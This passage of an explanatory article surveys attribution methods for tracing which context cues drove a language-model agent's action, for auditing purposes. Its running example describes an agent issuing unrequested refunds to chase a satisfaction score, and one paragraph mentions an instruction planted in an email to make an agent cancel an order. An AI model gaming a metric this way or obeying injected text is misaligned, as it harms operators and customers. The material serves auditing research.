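# How faithfully attribution methods identify the context cues behind an AI system's action

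## Actions, context cues and attribution scores

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an AI system's input contributed to a given output. Most grew out of work on single predictions, such as the label a classifier gives to an image. Researchers now also apply them to agents, which are language models that act through tools, for instance by calling a refund function or sending an email. An agent's input is all the text in the model's context when it acted, and the method gives each part of that text a score. People read these scores as an explanation of why the agent acted as it did. How far they can rely on that explanation depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computed.

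*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at an online shop, purely as an illustration. A customer asks what has happened to a delayed parcel, and the agent refunds the order. Nothing crashed and the customer may well be pleased, so a tool that looks for failed steps would not flag anything.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had earlier built and run a fuller version in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed at the top) defines an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction score reaches 90. The memory lists past success rates of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. It also holds logs of earlier conversations, including one in which a customer complained about a late package, got a refund and gave 100 out of 100. The new customer asks only about the exchange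 policy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, refunds the most recent order anyway.

A third version combines the first two and adds a written policy that allows refunds for parcels more than ten days late. At least four parts of the context could have influenced the agent: the system prompt's definition of success, the policy, the memory of highly rated refunds and the customer's message. Each of these is a context cue, meaning a token, sentence or larger component of the input that may have influenced the action.

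The shop's operator would like to know which of these cues mattered, because the repairs differ. If the memory caused the action, the operator can clear it or stop storing satisfaction scores there. If the definition of success caused it, a cleared memory will fill up again with the same kind of entry. If the policy caused it, perhaps nothing is wrong. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that auditors have such questions about successful runs too: whether the agent enforced a policy, whether it called tools it did not need, and where it got the value it put into a form. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, add refusals, where the aim is to find the trigger, and unsafe actions that follow from text planted in a tool's output.

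An agent's own justification may not identify the cues behind its action. The agent that Shao and colleagues ran justified its refund by citing the 99.5% figure and a particular log entry, but the prompt asked for the action first and the justification last, so the model wrote those reasons after it had committed to the refund. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, warn more generally that an agent's reasoning traces are self-reports, which can diverge from what drove the behaviour. Attribution methods instead use the model's probabilities or its internal computation.

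### From a history to a probability

At each step of an agent's work, the model receives one input, which the software around it assembles from the system prompt, the user's turns, any retrieved memories, the model's own earlier reasoning and the tool calls so far. Tool results are typically added to the end of the context, as *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) describes. If the agent looks up a parcel and the tool returns "in transit", those words become part of the input for the agent's next step.

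Qian and colleagues write this history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, and divide it into components of five types: user, thought, tool, observation and memory. Chen and colleagues use a similar sequence but treat a tool call and its result as one component, because together they make up a single exchange with the environment. The division determines what can receive a score. A memory treated as one component gets a single score, while splitting it into sentences gives the 99.5% line and the log about the late package separate scores. The components also include the agent's own reasoning. If the agent had written "a refund is the surest way to a high score" before acting, that sentence would be both a cue for the refund and a product of earlier cues.

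The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. A stack of layers then updates these lists. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the updates as a series of additions, in which every layer computes a result from the current list at a position and adds it to that list.

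There are two kinds of layer. An attention layer adds to each position a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones, and it recomputes the weights for every input. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer, transforms the list at each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also describes this division. Because MLP layers never combine positions, whatever the memory contributes to the refund has to pass through attention layers to reach the position where the model writes the action.

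At the last position, the model converts its list of numbers into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. It is zero if the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

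An action such as a call to the refund function is several tokens long. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the action's earlier tokens, so its log-probability is a sum. For an action *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and a context *C*:

$$\log P(a \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(a_k \mid C, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

If a three-token action has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole action has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. That figure means little on its own, because adding tokens almost always lowers it, but it is useful for comparing the same action across contexts. A model can compute the probability of any text after any context, whether or not it would have written that text. We can therefore take the refund the agent actually issued and compute how probable the same refund would have been without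 the memory.

### Choosing the target score

The target score is the number that a method tries to explain, and a cue's attribution score is the share of that number the method assigns to the cue. Somebody has to choose the target score, and the choice is easy to overlook. The obvious candidate is the log-probability of the refund, which corresponds to asking why the model produced a refund rather than anything else it could have written, including a greeting or a badly formed tool call. The operator more likely wants to know why the agent issued a refund rather than looking up the shipment. For that question, the target score is the logit of the refund minus the logit of the lookup.

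The two can rank the same cues differently. Suppose the refund call begins with the token "refund" and the lookup call with "lookup", and the model produces the following logits, which are invented for this example.

| Context | Logit of "refund" | Logit of "lookup" | Refund minus lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything present | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Customer's message removed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Memory removed | 4 | 6 | −2 |

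When the target score is the logit of "refund", removing the customer's message lowers the score by 4 points and removing the memory lowers it by 3. When the target score is the difference between the refund and lookup logits, removing the message has no effect, while removing the memory still lowers the score by 3. A complaint about a parcel makes refunds and lookups both more likely, so it explains why the agent did something about the parcel but not why it chose a refund. The memory explains that choice, because without it the lookup would have had the higher logit.

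The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same sum, so that sum cancels in the comparison.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, looked at why a model predicts one word rather than another. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Standard attribution scores for "barking" usually put the most weight on the word just before it, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But that doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig instead used the difference between the model's scores for "barking" and "crying" as the target, "dog" stood out as a reason. With "barking"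 and "walking", it was "stop".

They then tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, where English grammar determines which earlier word should decide the prediction. Scores for the difference in logits identified that word better overall than scores for the single token, which did not always beat random numbers. In most cases, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. That is encouraging for agents, whose cues may lie thousands of tokens back, but the test compared the scores with grammatical rules, which the model may not have followed. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also explains this difference in logits.

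In ordinary life, people explain why one thing happened rather than another. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) cites work in cognitive science and philosophy to show that an explanation depends on the alternative in view. In its example, a reading-comprehension question asks how Ann will travel, and the answer is "by train" rather than "on foot" because the letter mentions meeting her at the train station. For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues ask why the agent took this action now, relative to the alternatives available at that moment. Those alternatives usually come from the list of tools and responses open to the agent. Besides refunds, the memory in the refund agent of Shao and colleagues lists explaining the policy, offering an alternative solution and passing the customer to a human. The reason for giving a refund rather than explaining the policy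 may differ from the reason for giving one rather than passing the customer to a human.

One action can also contain several decisions. Liu and colleagues describe an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The agent chooses the cancellation tool based on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, and takes the reservation number from the customer's request. A single score for the whole call combines the two decisions. One remedy is to sum the log-probabilities of only the tokens for the decision being studied, either the tool's name or the reservation number.

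Liu and colleagues instead write an alternative action that leaves out the commitment under study. For the reservation number, the alternative is to go ahead without committing to that number. They then present the real action and the alternative to a model as options A and B, and take the difference between the logits of the two labels. They repeat this with the labels swapped and average the two results, since a model may be biased towards one letter. This avoids comparing texts of unequal length by their log-probabilities, which works badly. It also slightly changes what they measure, from how likely a model is to produce the action to which of two descriptions it picks.

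### Five families of methods and the access they need

Once the target score is fixed, there are several ways to divide it among the cues.

Removal methods delete or replace a cue, run the model again and record how much the target score changes. Gradient methods compute the rate at which the target score changes with very small changes to each token's embedding. Integrated gradients add up these rates along a path from a baseline input, which represents the absence of the cue, to the real input. Attention analysis examines the weights that the attention layers gave to earlier positions and treats a high weight on a cue as a sign that the model used it. Attribution graphs are diagrams that trace influence for a single prompt from the input tokens, through internal features (patterns of activity that researchers try to describe in words), to an output token.

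The methods an investigator can use depend first on access to the model. Chaduvula and colleagues divide explanation methods into those that need only a model's inputs and outputs and those that need its gradients, activations or other internals. Removal is in the first group. The investigator needs permission to run the model on an altered context and some way to learn the probability of the original action. If the provider returns text but no probabilities, the investigator can still run the agent many times with and without the memory and count the refunds, though this costs more and gives a somewhat noisy estimate.

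The other four families require access to the model's weights (its learned parameters). Gradients come from a backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients come from many such passes. Attention weights exist only inside the model, where outsiders cannot normally see them. Attribution graphs require the most, since researchers must first train a more interpretable replacement model to imitate parts of the original, then compute the graphs on it.

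Many deployed agents run on closed models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. For these agents, the available attribution methods are removing parts of the record or asking another language model to read the whole record and give an opinion. Both take more computation as the record gets longer. In trials by Liu and colleagues, removing history units one at a time took an average of about 41 model runs per question. For actions taken by GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, they instead computed gradients on open models of two to three billion parameters, which need two forward passes and one backward pass to rank every unit in the history. They say this method recovers the basis of the action as it appears in the visible record, which they distinguish from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation.

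## What it means for a cue to have driven an action

When the operator of the online shop concludes that the memory of highly rated refunds "drove" the agent's refund, the claim could mean several things. Evidence for one meaning may have no bearing on the others.

In the simplest sense, the memory drove the refund if it was necessary, meaning that the agent would not have issued the refund without it. Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that lawyers use the same idea as the "but-for" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces it to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed.

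The operator might instead mean that the memory alone would have produced the refund, which is a claim of sufficiency. "Alone" has to mean without the other cues that might explain the action. The customer's message and the list of tools must stay in place, because in an empty context the agent would have no customer to refund.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a sufficiency test on two language models that had to choose among four actions. In one condition the model saw the full state of a task, and in another only the field that determined the right action. In the control conditions it saw such things as surface context or a scrambled copy of that field. The test then computes how much accuracy the decisive field recovers by itself:

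$$\frac{A_{\text{only}} - A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{control}}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy, and the control figure comes from the best condition without the decisive field. For example, if accuracy were 90% with the full state, 30% in the best control and 75% with the field alone, the fraction would be 45/60, or 0.75. Accuracy here means agreement with the correct action. Someone investigating a mistaken refund would instead have to measure agreement with the action the agent took.

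A weaker claim is that the memory raised the probability of the refund. Agents often sample their output, so the same context can lead to a refund on one run and a lookup on the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis held that a chance event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without that cause. If a refund has a probability of 0.9 with the memory and 0.4 without it, the memory passes this test, though the agent might well have issued the refund anyway. Raising an event's probability is still different from causing it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, surgery lowers a patient's high risk of a heart attack but then causes one.

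Finally, a claim that a cue drove an action may be about provenance, meaning that the cue supplied a value the action used. Liu and colleagues describe an airline agent that took a reservation number from the customer's request. If the same number also appeared in a tool result, removing the request would leave the number in the agent's call unchanged, even if the model had copied it from the request. Provenance is therefore closer to production, which concerns what brought an effect about, than to dependence, which concerns what would have happened otherwise. *AUDITA* (2026), which concerns audits of harmful outcomes in multi-agent systems, mentions this philosophical distinction.

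### The OR and AND models

Two toy models give necessity and sufficiency exact meanings. Let *m* stand for the memory and *d* for the system prompt's definition of success, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The target score is 1 if the agent issues the refund and 0 if it doesn't.

$$\text{OR: } m + d - md \qquad\qquad \text{AND: } md$$

| Memory (*m*) | Definition (*d*) | OR score | AND score |
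|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR model, either cue is enough for the agent to give a refund. In the AND model, the agent needs both cues because the memory shows that refunds earn high ratings, and the definition gives it a reason to seek high ratings.

Both models act when both cues are present, so a single run with both cues cannot distinguish them, but removing the memory does. With *d* = 1, the OR formula becomes *m* + 1 − *m*, which equals 1 for any *m*, so the model still acts without the memory. The AND formula becomes *m*, so the action stops. Each cue is therefore sufficient but not necessary in the OR model, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND model.

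Removing the memory lowers the OR score by 1 − *d* and the AND score by *d*, so in both models the effect of one cue depends on whether the other is present. The term *md* produces this interaction. If the score were *m* + *d*, each cue would have the same effect in every context, and "the contribution of the memory" would be unambiguous.

The OR model with both cues present is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more cues would each have sufficed for the action. Removing one cue at a time leaves the score unchanged, so an investigator may wrongly conclude that nothing in the context led to the refund. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, criticizes research on the internal parts of neural networks for this problem, since investigators there commonly disable one component at a time. He recommends adding causes as well as removing them. Using both works on the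 toy models. Adding the memory when neither cue is present raises the OR score from 0 to 1, so insertion finds the cue that removal missed. In the AND model, only removal finds the cue.

Mueller reports that redundancy is widespread in trained networks, but that when he wrote, nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. He says several causes of one effect more often add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. Passages of text may well be more redundant than components, because people repeat themselves. For example, an operator can easily put the same refund rule in both the system prompt and the policy document.

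The choice of target score also affects whether a case looks overdetermined. Suppose the logit of the refund minus the logit of the lookup is −3 without either cue, and each cue adds 6. The difference is then 3 with one cue and 9 with both. If the agent has only those two options, the refund's probability is 0.05 with neither cue, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing one cue from the full context lowers the logit difference by 6 but the probability by only about five percentage points, and an agent that always picks the likelier action would still issue the refund. The same agent is therefore additive when measured by the logit difference, but very nearly an OR model when measured by probability.

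### What actual causation adds

The study of actual causation concerns what caused one particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. Its best-known formal theory comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In *Causes and Explanations*, they accept that an effect may not depend on its cause given the actual facts, and they ask whether it would depend on the cause if some of the other facts were different. To test the memory in the OR model, we suppose that the definition of success is absent. The refund then happens with the memory and not without it, so the memory is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the definition.

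Without restrictions on which arrangements count, the theory would classify too many things as causes, and Halpern later tightened these restrictions. In his modified version, we may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. The definition of success was present, so it has to stay present when we test the memory, and removing the memory then changes nothing. Only removing both cues stops the refund, so the cause is the pair, and each cue is "part of a cause". In the AND model, each cue is a cause by itself under every version of the theory, so only the modified version distinguishes the two models.

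Most importantly for attribution, the versions agree that the memory in the OR model is relevant even though removing it has no effect. The NESS test from law, which *AUDITA* adopts, gives the same result. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In the OR model, the memory alone forms a sufficient set, and the set would not be sufficient without it.

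A standing objection to all this is that the verdict depends on how we describe the case. Halpern gives an example with the structure of the OR model, in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down a forest. Under his modified definition, each is part of a cause. If we describe the same fire but add variables that record whether it started from lightning only, the match only or both, each becomes a cause in its own right. If we add only the variable for "match without lightning", the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one.

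Halpern calls this a feature, because the variables express what we care about. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) concludes that judgements of actual causation are subjective. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to name the cause of a refund, because two auditors could describe the run differently and both be right. They would still agree on what the agent did in each row of the table above. The rows are therefore firmer evidence than a verdict about "the" cause, which also depends on how the auditor chooses to describe the run.

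### Pre-emption and mediation

In overdetermination, neither cue interferes with the other, whereas in pre-emption, one cause produces the effect and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. She kills the dictator, even though her partner would have killed him if she had not fired.

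*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all women without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Neither being a man nor having good credit would alone have got her the loan, because the bank also rejects men with bad credit and women with good credit. But the bank never looked at her credit, so we blame its rule about women. To reach that answer formally, Urbaniak and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. With that fact fixed, she would have received the loan if she had been a man.

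An agent could easily follow the same pattern. Suppose it reads its memory first, acts on any successful refunds it finds there, and opens the written policy only if the memory is empty. In the original run it finds past refunds and issues a new one, which the policy would also have led it to do. If we clear the memory and run the agent again, it opens the policy and still issues the refund. To show that the memory drove the original refund, we have to clear the memory and also block the policy lookup, a step the agent never took in the original run. The agent then issues no refund.

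In this case, the log of the run would show that the policy's text never entered the context. When both cues were in the context, the pre-emption may happen inside the model, where no log records it. Mueller counts "backup heads" as an example. These are parts of attention layers that take over a function when researchers disable the part that normally performs it. The OR table can't reveal this kind of pre-emption, because it lists only cues and actions. A model in which both cues contribute can produce the same four rows as a model in which the memory prevents the definition from contributing.

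Raising the probability is also an unreliable test of causation here. The second assassin's presence made the dictator's death more likely but did not cause it. Likewise, having a policy on file may make refunds more likely across many runs but have played no part in this run.

Searching for all such cases would take a lot of computation. Urbaniak and colleagues note that exact tests of actual causation require searching exponentially many sets of facts to hold fixed, so people mostly apply them to small examples. A history of 40 components has about a trillion combinations of present and absent components. Urbaniak and colleagues propose sampling the combinations instead, which could miss a rare one that matters.

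A cue can also act through the agent's written reasoning, which is called mediation. For example, the memory might lead the agent to write that a refund is the surest way to a high score, and that thought might then lead it to issue the refund. The agent's last thought is the nearest cause of the refund, and the memory is an earlier cause.

If we delete the memory but keep the written thought, the model may still issue the refund, because the conclusion it needs is still in the context. If we delete the memory and let the agent redo its reasoning, it may never write the thought, and so may not issue the refund. In a simple case, the thought appears exactly when the memory is present, and the refund follows exactly when the thought is present. Deleting the memory then has no effect if the thought is held fixed, but prevents the refund if the agent redoes its reasoning. Both results are correct,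 but the first measures the memory's direct effect on the last step, while the second measures its total effect on the run, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to clear the memory.

Testing each link in a chain of events and joining the results can't reliably replace rerunning the agent, because the last event may not depend on the first even when each event depends on the one before it. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

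Suppose someone plants an instruction to cancel the order in an email the agent reads. The agent writes "ignore that and continue with the refund", and does so. Without that thought it would have cancelled the order, and it would not have written the thought without the email. But if the email had never been there, it would have issued the refund anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that a boulder that makes a hiker duck does cause the hiker's survival, and the email has the same relation to the refund. Blocking the email would not have prevented the refund, so an operator who only wants to know that doesn't need to decide whether Lewis was right.

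### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of which cue drove an action can be convincing but false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

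Suppose the customer's parcel is late enough for a refund under the shop's written policy. We run the agent with each combination of policy and memory, and it issues the refund whenever the memory is present and never when it is absent. The policy makes no difference, so it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Yet any reviewer would accept an attribution method that gave the policy the highest score, because the policy is the reason a good employee would have had. Removing the policy only once, with the memory in place, would not have shown that it had no effect, because the agent could have been following an OR model, in which either cue alone is enough for a refund.

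Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to answer keys written by people, because these reflect what a model ought to rely on. Explanations have to cover the model's mistakes as well, and a model that makes a mistake may have relied on something no sensible person would pick. This counts against treating agreement with human annotations as proof of faithfulness, however many annotators there are and however carefully they work.

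An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will go wrong on some inputs. A critic can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and showing that one method after another is "not faithful" doesn't help anyone choose between them. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For the shop, a method that works well on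 refund decisions and badly on free-text replies could still be worth using.

They leave open how to measure this. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, build on two assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind earlier work. They test whether saliency scores stay the same under changes that should not affect how the model decides. One change swaps nouns within a fixed sentence template, so that "the nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "the woman bought the boy a gift because". The scores leading to "she" should keep the same pattern. Another change replaces the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it.

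Failing the noun test is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method works. A method that always gave the second word the highest score would pass because it is consistent, and we would learn nothing about the model from it. The test with the smaller model is also valid only if two models with similar outputs reach them in similar ways, and the OR model is a reason to doubt that. One network could produce the outputs in the OR table by using both cues, and another by using the memory when it is present and the definition only when it is not.

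### Matching the intervention to the question

Interventions offer a more direct standard. An attribution is faithful for a stated question if it predicts what the model does under the intervention that matches that question. This standard applies to every family of methods, whatever they compute internally, and it treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, since predictions can be more or less accurate.

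| Claim about the memory | Matching intervention | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It was necessary | Remove it and keep the other cues | The refund disappears |
| It was sufficient | Keep it and remove the rival cues | The refund remains |
| It raised the probability | Remove it and recompute the probability of the same refund | The probability falls |
| It supplied a value | Replace the value in the memory | The value in the action changes to match |
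| It acted through the agent's reasoning | Remove it, first with the old reasoning in place, then with new reasoning | The refund disappears only in the second case |

The words "for a stated question" matter because one number per cue cannot answer every question. Suppose we give the memory a score *a* and the definition a score *b*, and predict the OR model's output by adding the scores of the cues present. The rows with a single cue require *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, but the row with both cues requires *a* + *b* = 1. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the row with neither cue forces it to be zero. The AND model fails in the same way, with *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *a* + *b* = 1. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of highlighted text assume that different parts of an input contribute independently, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption. When that assumption fails,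 a score that is faithful about the effect of removing one cue can be badly wrong about the effect of removing two.

One objection is that an intervention changes the situation it is supposed to explain. Once we delete the memory, the model processes a different text, perhaps in a different way. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. "Removing" the pair by setting both to their average puts them at the centre, where no input would have put them. A history that contains a tool call but no result may be just as unusual an input for an agent. In cases of pre-emption, the intervention also activates a backup that was idle in the original run.

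The objection has little force against claims of necessity, because those claims are already about an altered situation. Asking whether the agent would have issued the refund without the memory means asking about a context that lacks it, although there may be several reasonable ways to construct that context. The objection is more serious for claims about provenance. If the customer's message and a tool result contain the same reservation number, we can change the number in one of them and see which the agent uses. But the agent now faces two conflicting numbers, and it may use the tool result because of the conflict. The experiment therefore shows which source the agent uses when the two differ, but we would need evidence from the computation in the original run to find out which one it copied from when they matched.

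## Removing or replacing a cue and running the model again

The simplest removal test is leave-one-out. We take the action that the agent produced and compute its log-probability given the full context. Then we delete one cue, compute the log-probability of the same action again, and subtract:

$$s(c) = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus c)$$

Here *C* \ *c* is the context *C* without the cue *c*. If the refund has a probability of 0.9 with the memory and 0.4 without it, the memory's score is log 0.9 − log 0.4, or about 0.81. A score near zero means the deletion made little difference. A negative score means the deletion made the action more likely, as it might if we deleted a policy line that discourages refunds. We then put the cue back and delete the next one, so *n* cues take *n* + 1 runs, including the one with the full context.

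In the toy models with both cues present, each cue's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0 under OR and 1 − 0 = 1 under AND. The scores add up to 0 in the OR model and 2 in the AND model, although in both models the full context raises the target score by 1 over the empty context. Each leave-one-out score therefore measures the effect of one deletion, not a share of the total effect.

### Deleting many cues at once

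*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random subsets of the context, instead of single cues, to find the text that led a model to a statement. This may differ from the text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence led to the statement even though nothing in the context supports it.

Their method splits the context into sentences and, for each run, keeps or deletes every sentence at random with equal chances. It records the probability *p* of the original response each time, converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fits a linear model to the results:

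$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

Each *v* is 1 if the run kept that sentence and 0 if it didn't, and the weights *w* are the attribution scores. The conversion helps because a straight line can go below 0 or above 1, outside the range of a probability. It also suits cues whose effects add up in logits. In the earlier example, where each cue added 6 to the difference between the refund and lookup logits, the fit would recover a weight of 6 for each. Leave-one-out on the log-probability would give each only about 0.05, because the refund is nearly certain with either cue alone.

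The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that only a few sentences usually matter. They count a sentence as mattering if deleting it changes the response's probability at least twofold. Because so few sentences matter, they can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, they fitted scores for 98 sentences with 32 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

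But a linear model has no term for interactions. If we fit one directly to the 0-or-1 target scores in the four rows of the OR table, with no penalty, each cue gets a weight of 0.5. The fitted model predicts 0.75 for one cue and 1.25 for two, but the correct value is 1 in both cases. The AND table also gives weights of 0.5, with predictions of 0.25 for one cue and 0.75 for two, where the correct values are 0 and 1. So the method finds the two cues that leave-one-out missed in the OR model, but we can no longer tell from its scores whether one cue would have been enough.

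Shapley values have the same weakness. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To calculate them, we add the cues to an empty context one at a time, record how much each raises the target score, and average over every possible order. In the OR model, the memory adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. In the AND model, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which also gives 0.5. Shapley values do always add up to the difference between the full and the empty context, so they can be called shares. An exact calculation needs the target score for every subset of cues, so for long histories people estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

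Even leave-one-out takes a lot of compute when the cues are single tokens, because a history of 100,000 tokens requires 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out scores together. They give each token a variable that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), and raising it gradually hides the token from the attention layers. The target score is then a smooth function of these variables, so its derivatives with every token present can predict the score with one token removed. A backward pass gives the first derivatives for all the tokens at once. There are far too many higher derivatives to compute, so the algorithm samples them along random directions. For the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable, it then removes the token completely and runs the model again.

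The number of calls to the model grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and doesn't depend on prompt length. For an ε of 0.01, the expression comes to about 215, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The accuracy guarantee requires the higher derivatives to shrink quickly, and their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, are consistent with that. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use the method on a closed model. The method reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out but doesn't change what leave-one-out measures, so both cues in an OR model would still score about zero.

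| Method | Model runs for *n* cues | Each cue's score, OR | Each cue's score, AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit to random subsets | Chosen by the investigator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What stands in for the missing cue

To run the model without the memory, we have to decide what, if anything, to put in its place. We could delete the entry, leaving no gap. We could mask it, either by writing a placeholder such as "[removed]" or by blocking attention to it. Or we could replace it with fluent text, such as a log of a customer asking about opening hours.

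Deleting a memory tests what the agent would do with a shorter context, while replacing it tests what the agent would do with a different memory. If the new memory gives a refund success rate of only 2%, the drop in the refund's probability combines the effect of removing a good record with the effect of adding a bad one. Setting a baseline for integrated gradients involves the same choice.

Deletion and masking can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything the model saw in training. If a sentence is missing many words, the probability of the model's original action may fall because the input is strange, even if those words didn't influence the action.

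Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altering a text makes it abnormal for the model being tested. They classified short film reviews as positive or negative with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, one with extra training on that task and the other a general instruction-following model. They altered between 10% and 50% of the words that an attribution method had ranked highest, and counted an altered review as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. To produce fluent substitutes, they trained three other language models to fill the gaps with text meant to reverse the classification.

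| What replaced the words | Abnormal inputs, instruction-following model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 20–81% |
| A placeholder token | 93–100% |
| Nothing, with the words hidden from attention | 63–81% |
| An editor's fluent text | 1–11% |

The rates are given as ranges because the three attribution methods each select different words to alter. For the version with extra training, the rate was at most 2.3% with every kind of replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to the training, which makes a model less sensitive to the style of its input. Most agents run on general models, so the higher rates probably apply better to them. However, deleting one memory from a long history changes it much less than deleting half the words of a short review.

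The type of replacement also affected which attribution methods came out best. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked methods by how few words had to be altered to flip the classification. On the specially trained model, all types of replacement gave similar rankings. On the general model, the three editors still gave similar rankings, but the rankings from deletion, placeholders and hidden words had little in common.

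With the editors in use, the methods also did worse on the general model. For the specially trained model, one gradient method needed to alter about 33% of the words in a film review on average, compared with 45% when words were picked at random. For the general model, it needed to alter about 41%, and the random figure was still 45%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for the general model. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of altered inputs, did little better than random choice on either model.

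Fluent text solves the problem of strange inputs but introduces another. The editors had instructions to reverse the classification, so they added evidence for "negative" as well as removing evidence for "positive". The test therefore shows how easily someone can change the decision by rewriting certain words, which is only loosely related to how much the original words contributed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may find shortcuts that happen to flip the model's decision. The agreement among the three editors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three learned from the same kind of training examples.

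### Retraining the model on what is left

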